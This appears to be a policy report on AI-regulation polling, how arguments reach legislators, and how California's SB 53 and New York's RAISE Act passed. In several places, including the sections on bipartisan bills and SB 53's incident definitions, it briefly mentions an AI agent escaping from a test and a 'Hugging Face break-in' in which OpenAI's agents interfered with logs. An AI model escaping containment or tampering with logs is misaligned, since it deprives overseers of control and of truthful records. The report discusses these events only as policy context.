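| Existing laws already make companies liable | 62% | 66% | 60% |
| Caution will raise costs and hurt innovation | 60% | 65% | 57% |
| The market will punish companies that harm customers | 59% | 66% | 54% |

Afterward, 79 percent favored the proposal, including 84 percent of Republicans, 81 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of independents. Seventy-eight percent supported audits of programs already in use, and 74 percent would make companies tell the government how they trained their AI. All three results were within 2 points of those from a similar survey in 2024.

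The argument about speed and cutting corners closely resembles the one legislators make. Respondents read that companies are "often reckless in their pursuit of profit" and that more caution about social media might have prevented some of today's problems. People in both parties rated the argument convincing, but the ratings don't show that it changes minds, because everyone read every argument, leaving no comparison group, and the program did not ask for opinions beforehand.

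Many people also found arguments on both sides convincing. Since 84 percent accepted the argument about cutting corners and 69 percent the one about biased officials, at least 53 percent must have accepted both. Republicans were more receptive than Democrats to every argument against testing, but their support for testing was slightly higher. A voter who agrees that bureaucrats might abuse their power may therefore still support the bill.

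The survey presented the arguments against the proposal last, just before the final question, which makes the 79 percent support more impressive. However, the briefing before the arguments compared the tests with those for new drugs, which may have made the proposed tests seem ordinary. The final question also had no "not sure" option. On a separate scale of acceptability, 70 percent rated the proposal above "just tolerable," so some of the 79 percent were probably lukewarm. The proposal concerned programs that make decisions about people, so the result is weak evidence of opinion on testing frontier models for catastrophic risks.

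### Safety, innovation and who should regulate

The seven-country survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* used a conjoint experiment to test which features of a rule matter most to people. In December 2025 the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg had 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States choose between pairs of imaginary proposals. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed for safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether regulation was national or international.

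People chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, or roughly 56 percent to 44 percent if each aim appeared equally often. The gaps in support between government and company control, and between international and national regulation, were about a quarter as large. The preference for safety was consistent across AI in workplaces, policing and war. Political ideology made no difference to people's choices, but those who thought AI was risky or would affect them personally cared more about safety.

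Preferences for government over company control vary by country, which complicates the argument that companies cannot be left to check themselves. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese preferred government control, but Indians and South Africans had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred company control. For AI at work, people across the seven countries had no clear preference either. A legislator who talks only about government authority may therefore be stressing something that matters less to people than the safety it is meant to produce.

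The small effect is consistent with the AI Policy Institute's finding that people favored government-led standards by 62 percent to 24. People answering the institute's question had nothing else to weigh, while someone in the experiment who preferred government control might still have picked a company-run proposal because it put safety first.

### Billionaires and British voters

*UK Compass*, a report by the research groups Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, claims that one message about AI unites British voters at opposite ends of politics. It uses a YouGov survey from December 2025 with an effective sample of 2,774 adults. The report is partly a guide for campaigners, but it labels its strategic advice separately from its findings.

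Given two options, 63.5 percent of people chose to "rein in the unchecked power of billionaires" and 27.1 percent chose to "encourage and support business and engineers to drive growth." The first option was chosen by 90 percent of Green voters, 62 percent of Labour voters and 55 percent of voters for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. Conservatives split almost evenly, with 47 percent for the first option and 49 percent for the second. The report concludes that campaigners could win over both Green and Reform voters by presenting AI regulation as a check on billionaires.

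That may work, but the survey did not test it. The two options, as the report gives them, mention neither AI nor a law, and all respondents chose between the same two. Someone might want to curb billionaires through taxes and have no view on AI audits. It's also unclear how much campaigners need such a message, since 85 percent of respondents in the same survey wanted stronger laws to make AI safe.

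Naming a particular billionaire could also divide the coalition. Forty-four percent of Reform voters had a favorable view of Elon Musk, compared with 3 percent of Greens, so Reform voters who dislike billionaires in general may still defend him.

The researchers also ran dial tests of five policy messages. The messages that named a responsible party, a consequence and a remedy scored best. Hopeful messages without a clear plan scored well while people were listening, but much worse after people reflected on them. Speechwriters who rely on the moment-by-moment scores could therefore overrate such messages.

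### How party cues work

Attitudes to Musk matter because people often judge a policy partly by who supports it. Few voters have time to study an AI bill, so they may rely on party cues instead. If a leader they trust opposes the bill, they may reasonably guess that they would oppose it too. People can also reject a policy because the other party's leader likes it.

The political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope showed how strongly a party leader can change support for a policy in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019). They randomly told some people that Trump supported a liberal position and others that he supported a conservative one. Strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics were especially likely to follow him in either direction.

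The joint California poll offers weak evidence of the same pattern. After hearing each side's arguments on SB 1047, 61 percent of Democrats agreed more with supporters and 24 percent with opponents. Another question named prominent people on each side, including Musk among the supporters and the Democrats Nancy Pelosi and London Breed among the critics. On that question, 50 percent of Democrats sided with supporters and 32 percent with critics. Republican support barely changed, from 46 to 47 percent. Democrats may have been following Pelosi or avoiding Musk, but the second question also gave different arguments, and the pollsters did not randomly assign respondents to hear the names.

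Mentioning Trump may increase Republican support for a testing rule. In May 2026, ARI told Republican voters that Trump was considering a plan for the government to test advanced AI before release, and 77 percent supported it (47 percent strongly and 30 percent somewhat). In June, the AI Policy Institute asked about government testing without naming Trump but included critics' objections, and 65 percent of Republicans supported it. Either difference in wording could explain the 12-point gap.

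In the June survey, 56 percent of Democrats supported testing by the federal government, which Trump led at the time. Support was higher among Republicans. But 72 percent of Democrats, and the same share of Republicans, supported a bill that would make companies test their own models. Some Democrats may have supported safety testing but distrusted the Trump administration to do it.

Voters have not had very clear cues to follow. In an NBC News poll from early 2026, 33 percent found both parties inadequate on AI and 24 percent saw little difference between them (The Washington Times, 2026). In September, only slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle AI (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*).

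### Why AI has not polarized voters

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran an experiment to find out why politicians have not made AI a more divisive issue. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a statement by a fictitious politician about AI, automation and the economy. An optimistic version promised new jobs and policies to promote the technology, a pessimistic version warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, and a balanced version combined elements of both. A control group read no statement.

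In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4.0, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The effects on support for particular policies were less consistent. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for constraints on big technology companies. A politician who alarms people about AI may therefore persuade them that politicians should intervene without persuading them to support a particular law.

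Participants could also choose to support one of three petitions that matched the statements. Forty-five percent of the control group were willing to sign one. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered that by 3.0 and 3.5 points. The pessimistic statement, which is the most like a speech for binding rules, had no significant effect, so the paper's subtitle, "politicizing AI reduces mobilization potential," is too broad. Only about 3 percent of participants went on to sign a petition online.

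The statements tended to move people away from their earlier views. The optimistic one mostly affected pessimists, and the pessimistic one mostly affected optimists. Battiston and colleagues argue that this gives parties little reason to take extreme positions on AI, because most of the public is uncertain and fairly moderate. With immigration, by contrast, a party can gain by exciting people who already agree with it.

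This explanation is plausible for 2024 but may not hold later. The experiment measured polarization by how many people chose the optimistic or pessimistic petition over the balanced one, not by the gap between parties. The politician was invented, so nobody could respond out of loyalty to a real leader. The effects had also faded about two months later, when a second survey of 2,991 of the participants found no difference in policy views between people who had read different statements. A real president can repeat a message for months to supporters who are already loyal.

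### The "hoax" remark

On September 14, 2026, President Trump called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax." If Republicans treated this as a party cue, their concern should have fallen relative to that of Democrats. Several pollsters published results by party around that time:

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Late May to early June | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
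| Politico, in The Express Tribune | September 13–15 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters |
| *Trump and AI* | September 15–16 | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% |
| YouGov | September 18–21 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |

The figures for Republican concern, 60 percent and then 29 percent within a week, are not comparable. The 60 percent includes everyone who saw a moderate risk, while the 29 percent, from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), counts only those who called AI's risks "very serious." The Politico poll is also of little use for measuring the remark's effect, because its interviews took place both before and after the remark.

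Only the question about speed was asked in similar form before and after September 14, and the gap between the parties on it grew from 5 points to 22. A party cue could have widened the gap, but so could the change of pollster and wording. Between the two polls, the public also learned of the Hugging Face break-in, and leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown. Either event could have affected Democrats and Republicans differently.

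The parties may also have been moving apart for other reasons. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but barely changed among conservatives, from 45 to 44 percent. Republican opinion was also shifting in different directions before the remark. In May, Axios (2026) reported that 44 percent of Republicans had become more positive about AI over the past year, compared with 35 percent of Democrats. Yet Gallup (2026) found that Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had fallen from 41 to 35 percent.

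The polls rule out a Republican collapse in support for safety measures. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 86 percent of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies. If 30 percent of the sample was Republican, at least 53 percent of those Republicans must have supported the standards, even if everyone who didn't support them was Republican. A smaller shift could easily have gone unnoticed, because with 350 Republicans in each of two polls, a change of less than about 7 points could be chance.

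Many Republicans may not have known what position to take from Trump. In *Trump and AI* (2026), the survey of 1,007 likely voters taken in the two days after the remark, 77 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI. Another 18 percent disapproved of it and 42 percent were unsure. Asked whether Trump put innovation or safety first, 42 percent of Republicans said innovation, 28 percent said safety and 30 percent did not know. Two weeks later, Trump signed the White House accord on AI safety.

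## How arguments reach legislators

Legislators also hear arguments about AI from lobbyists, expert witnesses, constituents and party leaders. Researchers have studied each of these routes, but mostly with data from before 2024, and they have rarely been able to measure votes.

### An experiment with 7,300 offices

The most rigorous study is a field experiment by the political scientists Daniel Schiff (no connection with Senator Schiff's bill) and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly every one in the United States, inviting legislators to a December webinar on AI policy.

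Each office received one of six emails at random. Some included a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others included neutral facts and a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank. Each type had two versions, one stressing economic and international competition and the other social and ethical effects. An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked a link to more material, clicked to register for the webinar or attended it.

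Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, found that expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control emails and that stories raised it by 34 percent. They treat the two as equally effective. They also found that the ethical and economic versions did equally well, regardless of party.

Both increases are relative to the control group, so the absolute effect depends on how many control offices engaged. If 100 in every 1,000 did, expert information would have raised the number to 128 and stories to 134. If only 20 did, the numbers would have been about 26 and 27. State legislators often ignore such emails. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) describes a follow-up survey sent to 7,355 legislators that December, in which only 129 offices, about 2 percent, took part. Clicking a link is much easier than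 answering a survey, so engagement with the earlier emails may well have been higher.

Clicking a link doesn't necessarily indicate support for a bill, since a legislative aide might open a fact sheet to find arguments against regulation. Research on other issues suggests that a message can attract attention without winning support. In the first two of five trials described in Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention*, legislators were more likely to click on a fact sheet about substance use when the sender included a personal story. But Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that stories can reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies.

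A better test would measure legislators' positions. The political scientist Adam Zelizer described such a test to the Niskanen Center, a think tank. He met about 75 legislators in a Southern state and briefed each on four bills, chosen at random from 16, to see whether the briefings changed their positions. Researchers could run a similar test with an AI testing bill, briefing some legislators on escaped AI agents and others on the cost to small companies.

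The Schiffs' experiment also predates ChatGPT, and its ethical message was about harms such as wrongful arrest. Legislators were as willing to read about AI's social harms as about its economic promise, but the experiment did not test how they would respond to a warning about catastrophic risk or weak oversight.

Legislative offices engaged more in states that had not yet passed AI legislation, and in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. Part-time legislatures were the least likely to look at outside information, though they probably need it most.

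### Who testified in the Senate

A hearing gives advocates more time with legislators than an email, but only if the committee invites them. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed six hearings on AI oversight that Blumenthal's Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach concludes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and that their accounts of AI made some remedies seem impossible.

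Leach's list of witnesses supports a weaker claim about who took part. Eight of the 21 are listed only as "tech industry," including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Three more are listed under both tech industry and academia or ethics research, and two had left the industry. At most 13 witnesses therefore came from industry, and not all of them spoke for companies. The 13 include Yoshua Bengio, who had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who appeared at a hearing for insiders. Leach also writes that industry supplied ten of sixteen participants, which doesn't match the list.

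Three witnesses represented media companies or their trade associations, but no witness on the list represented a labor union or a consumer group.

Leach identifies three accounts of AI that witnesses offered and senators repeated, each of which favored certain remedies.

**AI will bring enormous benefits.** Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help cure cancer, but added that "our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses," without Altman's qualification. Leach argues that such promises make present harms seem worth accepting, which favors light rules.

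One argument is that nobody can stop AI, so a pause is pointless and legislators can only manage how companies release it. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle." Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."

**American AI serves American values.** Rijul Gupta, who ran the deepfake detection company DeepMedia, warned senators against copying China's state-driven approach, which he contrasted with America's market-driven one. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation," meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself.

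It is harder to show that the senators got these ideas from the witnesses. At the first hearing, in May 2023, Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle", four months before Dally used the same image. Senator Coons spoke at the same hearing about promoting AI that strengthens democracy and open markets, before Gupta testified in 2024. Senators may have heard such arguments from companies in private, but they may equally have brought their own beliefs to the hearings. Leach gives examples of each account but doesn't count how often people used it, so readers can't tell how much of the 15 hours the three accounts took up.

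A larger problem for Leach's argument is that the senators running the hearings wanted binding rules. Blumenthal had been comparing AI with social media since the first hearing. In September 2023 he and Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, proposed that an independent body license developers of advanced models. Even Blumenthal's remark about a pause was part of an argument for law enforcement, since he went on to compare AI with a gold rush with no rules. If the industry was trying to persuade these two senators not to regulate it, it failed.

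However, companies can influence a law without preventing it. Altman had suggested licenses in May, and licensing may favor large companies that can afford to apply over new competitors. Leach's evidence fits this narrower kind of influence fairly well. The hearings left licensing, testing and liability open for discussion, while Blumenthal dismissed a pause even though he knew some experts had asked for one.

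### Whether the public leads Congress

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) tests whether the way the public talks about AI affects how members of Congress talk about it. The study covers 2017 through 2019 and uses 4.9 million Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Schiff used keyword lists to find messages about innovation, ethics or competition between countries. A message could fall into more than one group.

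The main model tests whether members of Congress posted more about AI in weeks when the public did. The table shows how their posting changed when public posting rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a number usually varies.

| Subject | Average congressional posts per week | Extra posts | Increase | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All posts about AI | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22% | Yes |
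| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20% | Yes |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13% | No |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 4% | No |

An equivalent rise in congressional posting was associated with only a 2 percent rise in the public's, which suggests that the public was leading. A second model, used to test whether one group's posts predicted another's in later weeks, gave similar results. Schiff concludes that the public influences congressional attention to AI in general and to its economic side, but has no special influence on attention to ethics.

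The result for ethics is uncertain. The published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval for the change that runs from a fall of about 5 percent to a rise of about 31 percent. That range includes the 20 percent increase for innovation, so the study doesn't show that Congress responded less to the public on ethics than on economics. With only about two congressional posts on ethics a week, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

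The study also cannot prove that the public caused any of these changes, and Schiff warns against reading the results as causal. A major product launch, for example, could lead both voters and legislators to post about AI in the same week. The people who used the hashtag were not typical voters either. Only about 5 percent of their posts touched on ethics, while 19 percent were about innovation.

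Over those three years, the share of Congress's posts about AI that discussed ethics grew from almost zero to about half. Among the public's posts about AI, that share grew only from 5 or 6 percent to about 8 percent. Members of Congress therefore took up ethical concerns without much prompting from people who posted about AI. They may have got these concerns from researchers, advocacy groups or the press, though the link between *New York Times* coverage of ethics and congressional posts was also not statistically significant.

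### What legislators say and how they vote

In the survey of 129 state legislative offices, conducted in late 2021 and early 2022, Republicans and Democrats largely agreed that AI was a problem. Sixty-five percent of legislators said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than easy to address.

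Among the legislators surveyed, 67 percent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Most Republicans wanted oversight that was less formal, though only 8 percent chose industry self-regulation. These figures are rough because the sample included only about 43 Democrats, and legislators interested in AI were probably more likely to answer.

Jacobson and colleagues also studied how three states passed AI laws:

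| Law | Main concern in the debate | What it did | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Secrecy of software that assesses defendants before trial | Opened the software's records to the public | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Privacy and transparency in job interviews | Required notice and consent | Bipartisan |
| Illinois, 2021 | Racial bias in hiring | Required some employers to report applicants' race | Some Republicans opposed |
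| Colorado, 2021 | Discrimination in insurance | Required insurers to test their systems and report the results | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Several risks of facial recognition, including bias | Paused purchases by police and schools | Bipartisan |

The Idaho bill shows how a sponsor can change arguments mid-debate. Supporters first said that the software could be racially biased, and the bill required proof that it was not. After opponents called this speculative, the sponsor, Republican Greg Chaney, stressed secrecy instead, saying that "we need to see inside the black box." Legislators removed the bias requirement, and the bill passed unanimously.

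Chaney changed the bill as well as the argument, so this case doesn't show that talking about transparency wins Republican votes or that talking about race loses them. The new version required much less of the software's makers. The bill also had an unusual ally in the American Bail Coalition, a trade group whose members lose business when courts release defendants without bail. The coalition's director helped draft the bill.

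Opposition from industry may also explain the difference between the two Colorado votes. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the 2021 bill or asked for major changes. Only two witnesses opposed the facial recognition bill, while six academics supported it. The facial recognition bill was arguably stricter, so Republicans were not simply voting against strict rules. With so few laws, researchers cannot separate the effect of the argument from those of the bill's contents and opponents. Because Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that passed, their cases don't show which arguments failed completely.

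Votes across many states show a similar division. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 1,700 individual votes from 32 final votes on AI bills between 2019 and 2022. It separates consumer protection bills, such as those against biased algorithms, from the rest, which mostly promote economic development.

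A Democrat had an estimated 99.8 percent chance of voting for a consumer protection bill, and a Republican had an 84 percent chance. Liberals of either party were also more likely to support these bills than conservatives were. On the other bills, neither party nor ideology made a consistent difference.

The 16-point gap is substantial, but most Republicans still voted yes. Those votes do not show that Republican legislators welcomed most proposals to regulate AI, because party leaders tend to hold final votes on bills they expect to pass. Of the 181 state AI bills in the researchers' data from 2018 to 2022, only 27 became law. A legislator who helped block a bill in committee would not be counted among the no votes.

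Parinandi and colleagues also found that votes on AI were becoming more partisan. At first the parties divided less over AI bills than over other bills, but by 2022 they divided more over AI bills. The researchers do not claim to know why. One possible reason is that early bills required little. In Illinois, for example, Republicans accepted notice and consent requirements, but two years later some objected to a reporting requirement. If so, both parties' stated concern about AI's risks could have stayed the same while the bills became harder for Republicans to support.

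### What changed after ChatGPT

Those surveys and votes all took place before ChatGPT's release or in the first weeks after it. For *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed elected officials in counties, towns and cities before and after the release. They received 524 responses in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023.

| Agreed that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
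|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16, while votes in state legislatures had been growing more partisan up to 2022. ChatGPT may have started to bring the parties together, but the two studies also measured different things. An official can agree that government should regulate AI without thinking about who would enforce the rules or what they would cost. When Hatz and colleagues asked about specific policies, Democrats supported most of them more than Republicans did, even though the parties expected AI to have similar effects.

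The two survey waves also used separate samples, so they show a change among local officials as a group, not how many individuals changed their minds. ChatGPT is a likely cause, but the researchers could not rule out other events. Local officials have little power over frontier developers, and 57 percent thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years. About half felt too poorly informed to make such decisions.

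Jacobson and colleagues think the opportunity for bipartisan laws has been shrinking since 2022. In their account, AI was not a partisan issue at first, and its developers lobbied badly. Developers have since become better organized, and some of the industry now spends heavily on elections. Legislators have also connected AI to issues on which the parties already disagree.

The federal bills of 2026 only partly fit this account. Hawley and Blumenthal, Hawley and Murphy, and Lieu and Moran have all crossed party lines to sponsor binding rules. One explanation consistent with the state cases is that an AI agent escaping from a test is a new problem, whereas racial bias in insurance was part of an old dispute. But a bill needs only one sponsor from each party to look bipartisan. In Illinois, some Republicans stopped supporting a bill when it went from requiring that applicants be told about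 AI to requiring companies to report to the state, and most of the federal bills would require far more.

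## How California and New York passed binding rules

Two states imposed safety duties on frontier AI developers while Congress was still debating whether to do so. California acted in September 2025, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill by the same author, and New York followed that December. Supporters had presented the vetoed bill mainly as a way to prevent catastrophes, but governors presented the laws they signed mainly as transparency measures. The laws are also much weaker than the vetoed bill, so their passage does not establish that the transparency argument was more persuasive.

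### SB 1047 and the prevention of catastrophe

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing power to train. The harms it named were mass casualties from biological and similar weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes by an AI system acting with little human oversight.

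The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers, before training a model, to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut it down. Before release, they would have had to test whether the model could cause one of the harms named in the bill, and they could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. From 2026, they would have needed an independent audit every year. They would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

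If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum fines would be $100 million and $300 million. The attorney general could also sue for damages.

Wiener's argument was similar to the one about speed that Blumenthal was making in Congress. "We have a history with technology of waiting for harms to happen," he said, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters*. Official documents could be much more alarming. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for legislators, opened with a letter from current and former AI company employees warning of human extinction, and described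 the bill as a strong framework for overseeing that danger.

In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from his office, Senator Scott Wiener also offered reassurance, calling SB 1047 "a light touch, commonsense measure" that codified commitments the largest companies had already made. He later made the same argument for its successor.

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, all business groups, opposed SB 1047. An early version exempted developers who could show that a model would not be dangerous, but CalChamber objected that they had to show this before training, when there was no model to test. The committee responded by removing the exemption, which was presumably not the change CalChamber wanted. CalChamber also feared that developers who published their models would have to be able to shut down copies on other people's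 computers. Legislators limited that duty to copies the developer controlled, but CalChamber still opposed the bill. After the veto, CalChamber (2024) said that the bill "would have stifled AI innovation."

The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed an amended version by 49 to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, and the Senate then approved it by 29 to 9. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, gives the last two votes as 48 to 16 and 30 to 9. On either count, the bill passed both chambers comfortably.

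### Newsom's veto and the expert report

Newsom vetoed the bill but accepted much of Wiener's argument. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified, "especially absent federal action by Congress."

He objected mainly that the bill selected models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give people a false sense of security. He complained that the bill ignored whether a system made important decisions or handled sensitive data. He also wanted rules that could adapt as the technology changed, and better evidence about how AI's abilities were developing.

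To get that evidence, he commissioned a report from a group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was published in June 2025. It recommended that developers disclose their risks and safety practices, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it did not endorse a bill. One of its historical examples was the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and cancer. The report also described third-party risk assessments as essential, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

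The report summed up its approach as "trust, but verify." Like SB 1047, it was concerned with catastrophe, but it framed the immediate problem as companies knowing much more about the danger than anyone else does. Disclosure is a more natural remedy for that than a ban on release.

The report probably also helped Wiener politically. In 2024 his best-known scientific supporters were the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Newsom was free to disagree with them. In 2025 Wiener could say that his bill carried out the advice of experts Newsom had chosen himself, which would have made a second veto harder to explain.

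### SB 53 and "trust but verify"

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, passed the Senate by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025. That vote is poor evidence of support for the eventual law, because Wiener added its main duties only in July, after the report came out. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, described the additions as a "trust-but-verify" approach that would codify companies' voluntary commitments and "level the playing field."

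The harms had changed little, so in Entman's terms Wiener kept the problem and changed the remedy. The findings at the start of the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), name AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

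Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must regularly give the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers and forbids false statements about catastrophic risk.

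Companies must follow the frameworks they publish, which makes a voluntary commitment binding, but they still write the commitment themselves. A company that wants to relax its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore does more to hold competitors to the same disclosure standard than to the same safety standard. OpenAI, for example, could still make the decision it made in 2025 to allow itself weaker safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model.

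#### What legislators cut

Wiener accepted large cuts to the bill shortly before the final votes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists them and says they were meant to address opponents' concerns. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation, and the revenue threshold for the main duties rose from $100 million to $500 million. The cuts also removed whistleblower protection for contractors, including outside testers.

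Legislators also removed the bill's requirement for independent audits, even though audits would not have begun until 2030. The delay was meant to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The law requires companies to describe how they use outside evaluators, but not to hire any. The slogan "trust but verify" therefore fits the earlier version of the bill better than the law, although the state can still check some claims through whistleblowers, incident reports and investigations by the attorney general.

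SB 53 also defines safety incidents more narrowly than SB 1047 did, and it may not cover events like the Hugging Face break-in. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and the break-in caused neither. OpenAI might still have to report such an event if its agents' interference with logs counted as deception that materially increased catastrophic risk, but its lawyers could dispute that. The break-in better fits SB 1047's definition, which would have covered a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt.

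A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, and 0.002 percent for one that earns $50 billion. It is unlikely to deter a company that could gain billions by releasing a model early. But SB 53 reaches further than its predecessor, SB 1047, by letting California fine a company for breaking its own framework before anything has gone wrong. SB 1047's largest fines applied only after harm or when there was an imminent threat.

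#### Who changed position

Senator Scott Wiener's office stressed in *What They Are Saying* that the new bill, SB 53, "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems." Anthropic had stopped short of endorsing SB 1047 but supported SB 53. In a letter the committee quoted, the company praised the bill's disclosure requirements and contrasted them with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts." It also argued that without a law, competition might push developers to cut back their safety programs.

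The California Chamber and TechNet moved from opposition to "oppose unless amended." They thanked Wiener for narrowing the bill, but objected that a company could owe $1 million for a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct violations. The Chamber of Progress remained opposed. The changes in position suggest that the bill's content mattered to companies, since both Anthropic and the business groups discussed particular duties.

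The Assembly passed SB 53 with 59 votes (FastDemocracy, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). The Senate approved the final version 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Newsom signed it on September 29.

*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) puts the industry in its headline and says the law balances safety and growth. It also says the law fills a gap left by the federal government's failure to pass a "comprehensive, sensible AI policy." The Center for AI Safety had backed SB 1047, and *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, in its AI Safety Newsletter, called SB 53 a "weaker sequel."

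### New York's RAISE Act

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, both Democrats, introduced New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2025. New York Law Journal (2025) quotes its purpose as requiring safety reports "in order to limit critical harm." To support their warning of such harm, the bill's drafters pointed out that AI companies, scientists and international bodies were already preparing for the dangers of advanced AI. Bores, who later faced heavy industry spending when he ran for Congress, argued that the bill would hold companies to safety practices many of them had already promised. The governor made most of her changes to the bill after the legislature had passed it.

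The version of the bill that New York's legislature passed in June required large developers to follow a safety plan and report incidents within 72 hours. It also barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a duty similar to one in SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed nine months earlier. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The state Senate passed the bill by 58 votes to 1.

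Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed weakening the bill after the technology industry lobbied against it, as Ha (2025) reported in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. In an arrangement common in New York, Hochul signed the original bill on December 19 even though she still wanted changes, which legislators promised to pass the following year.

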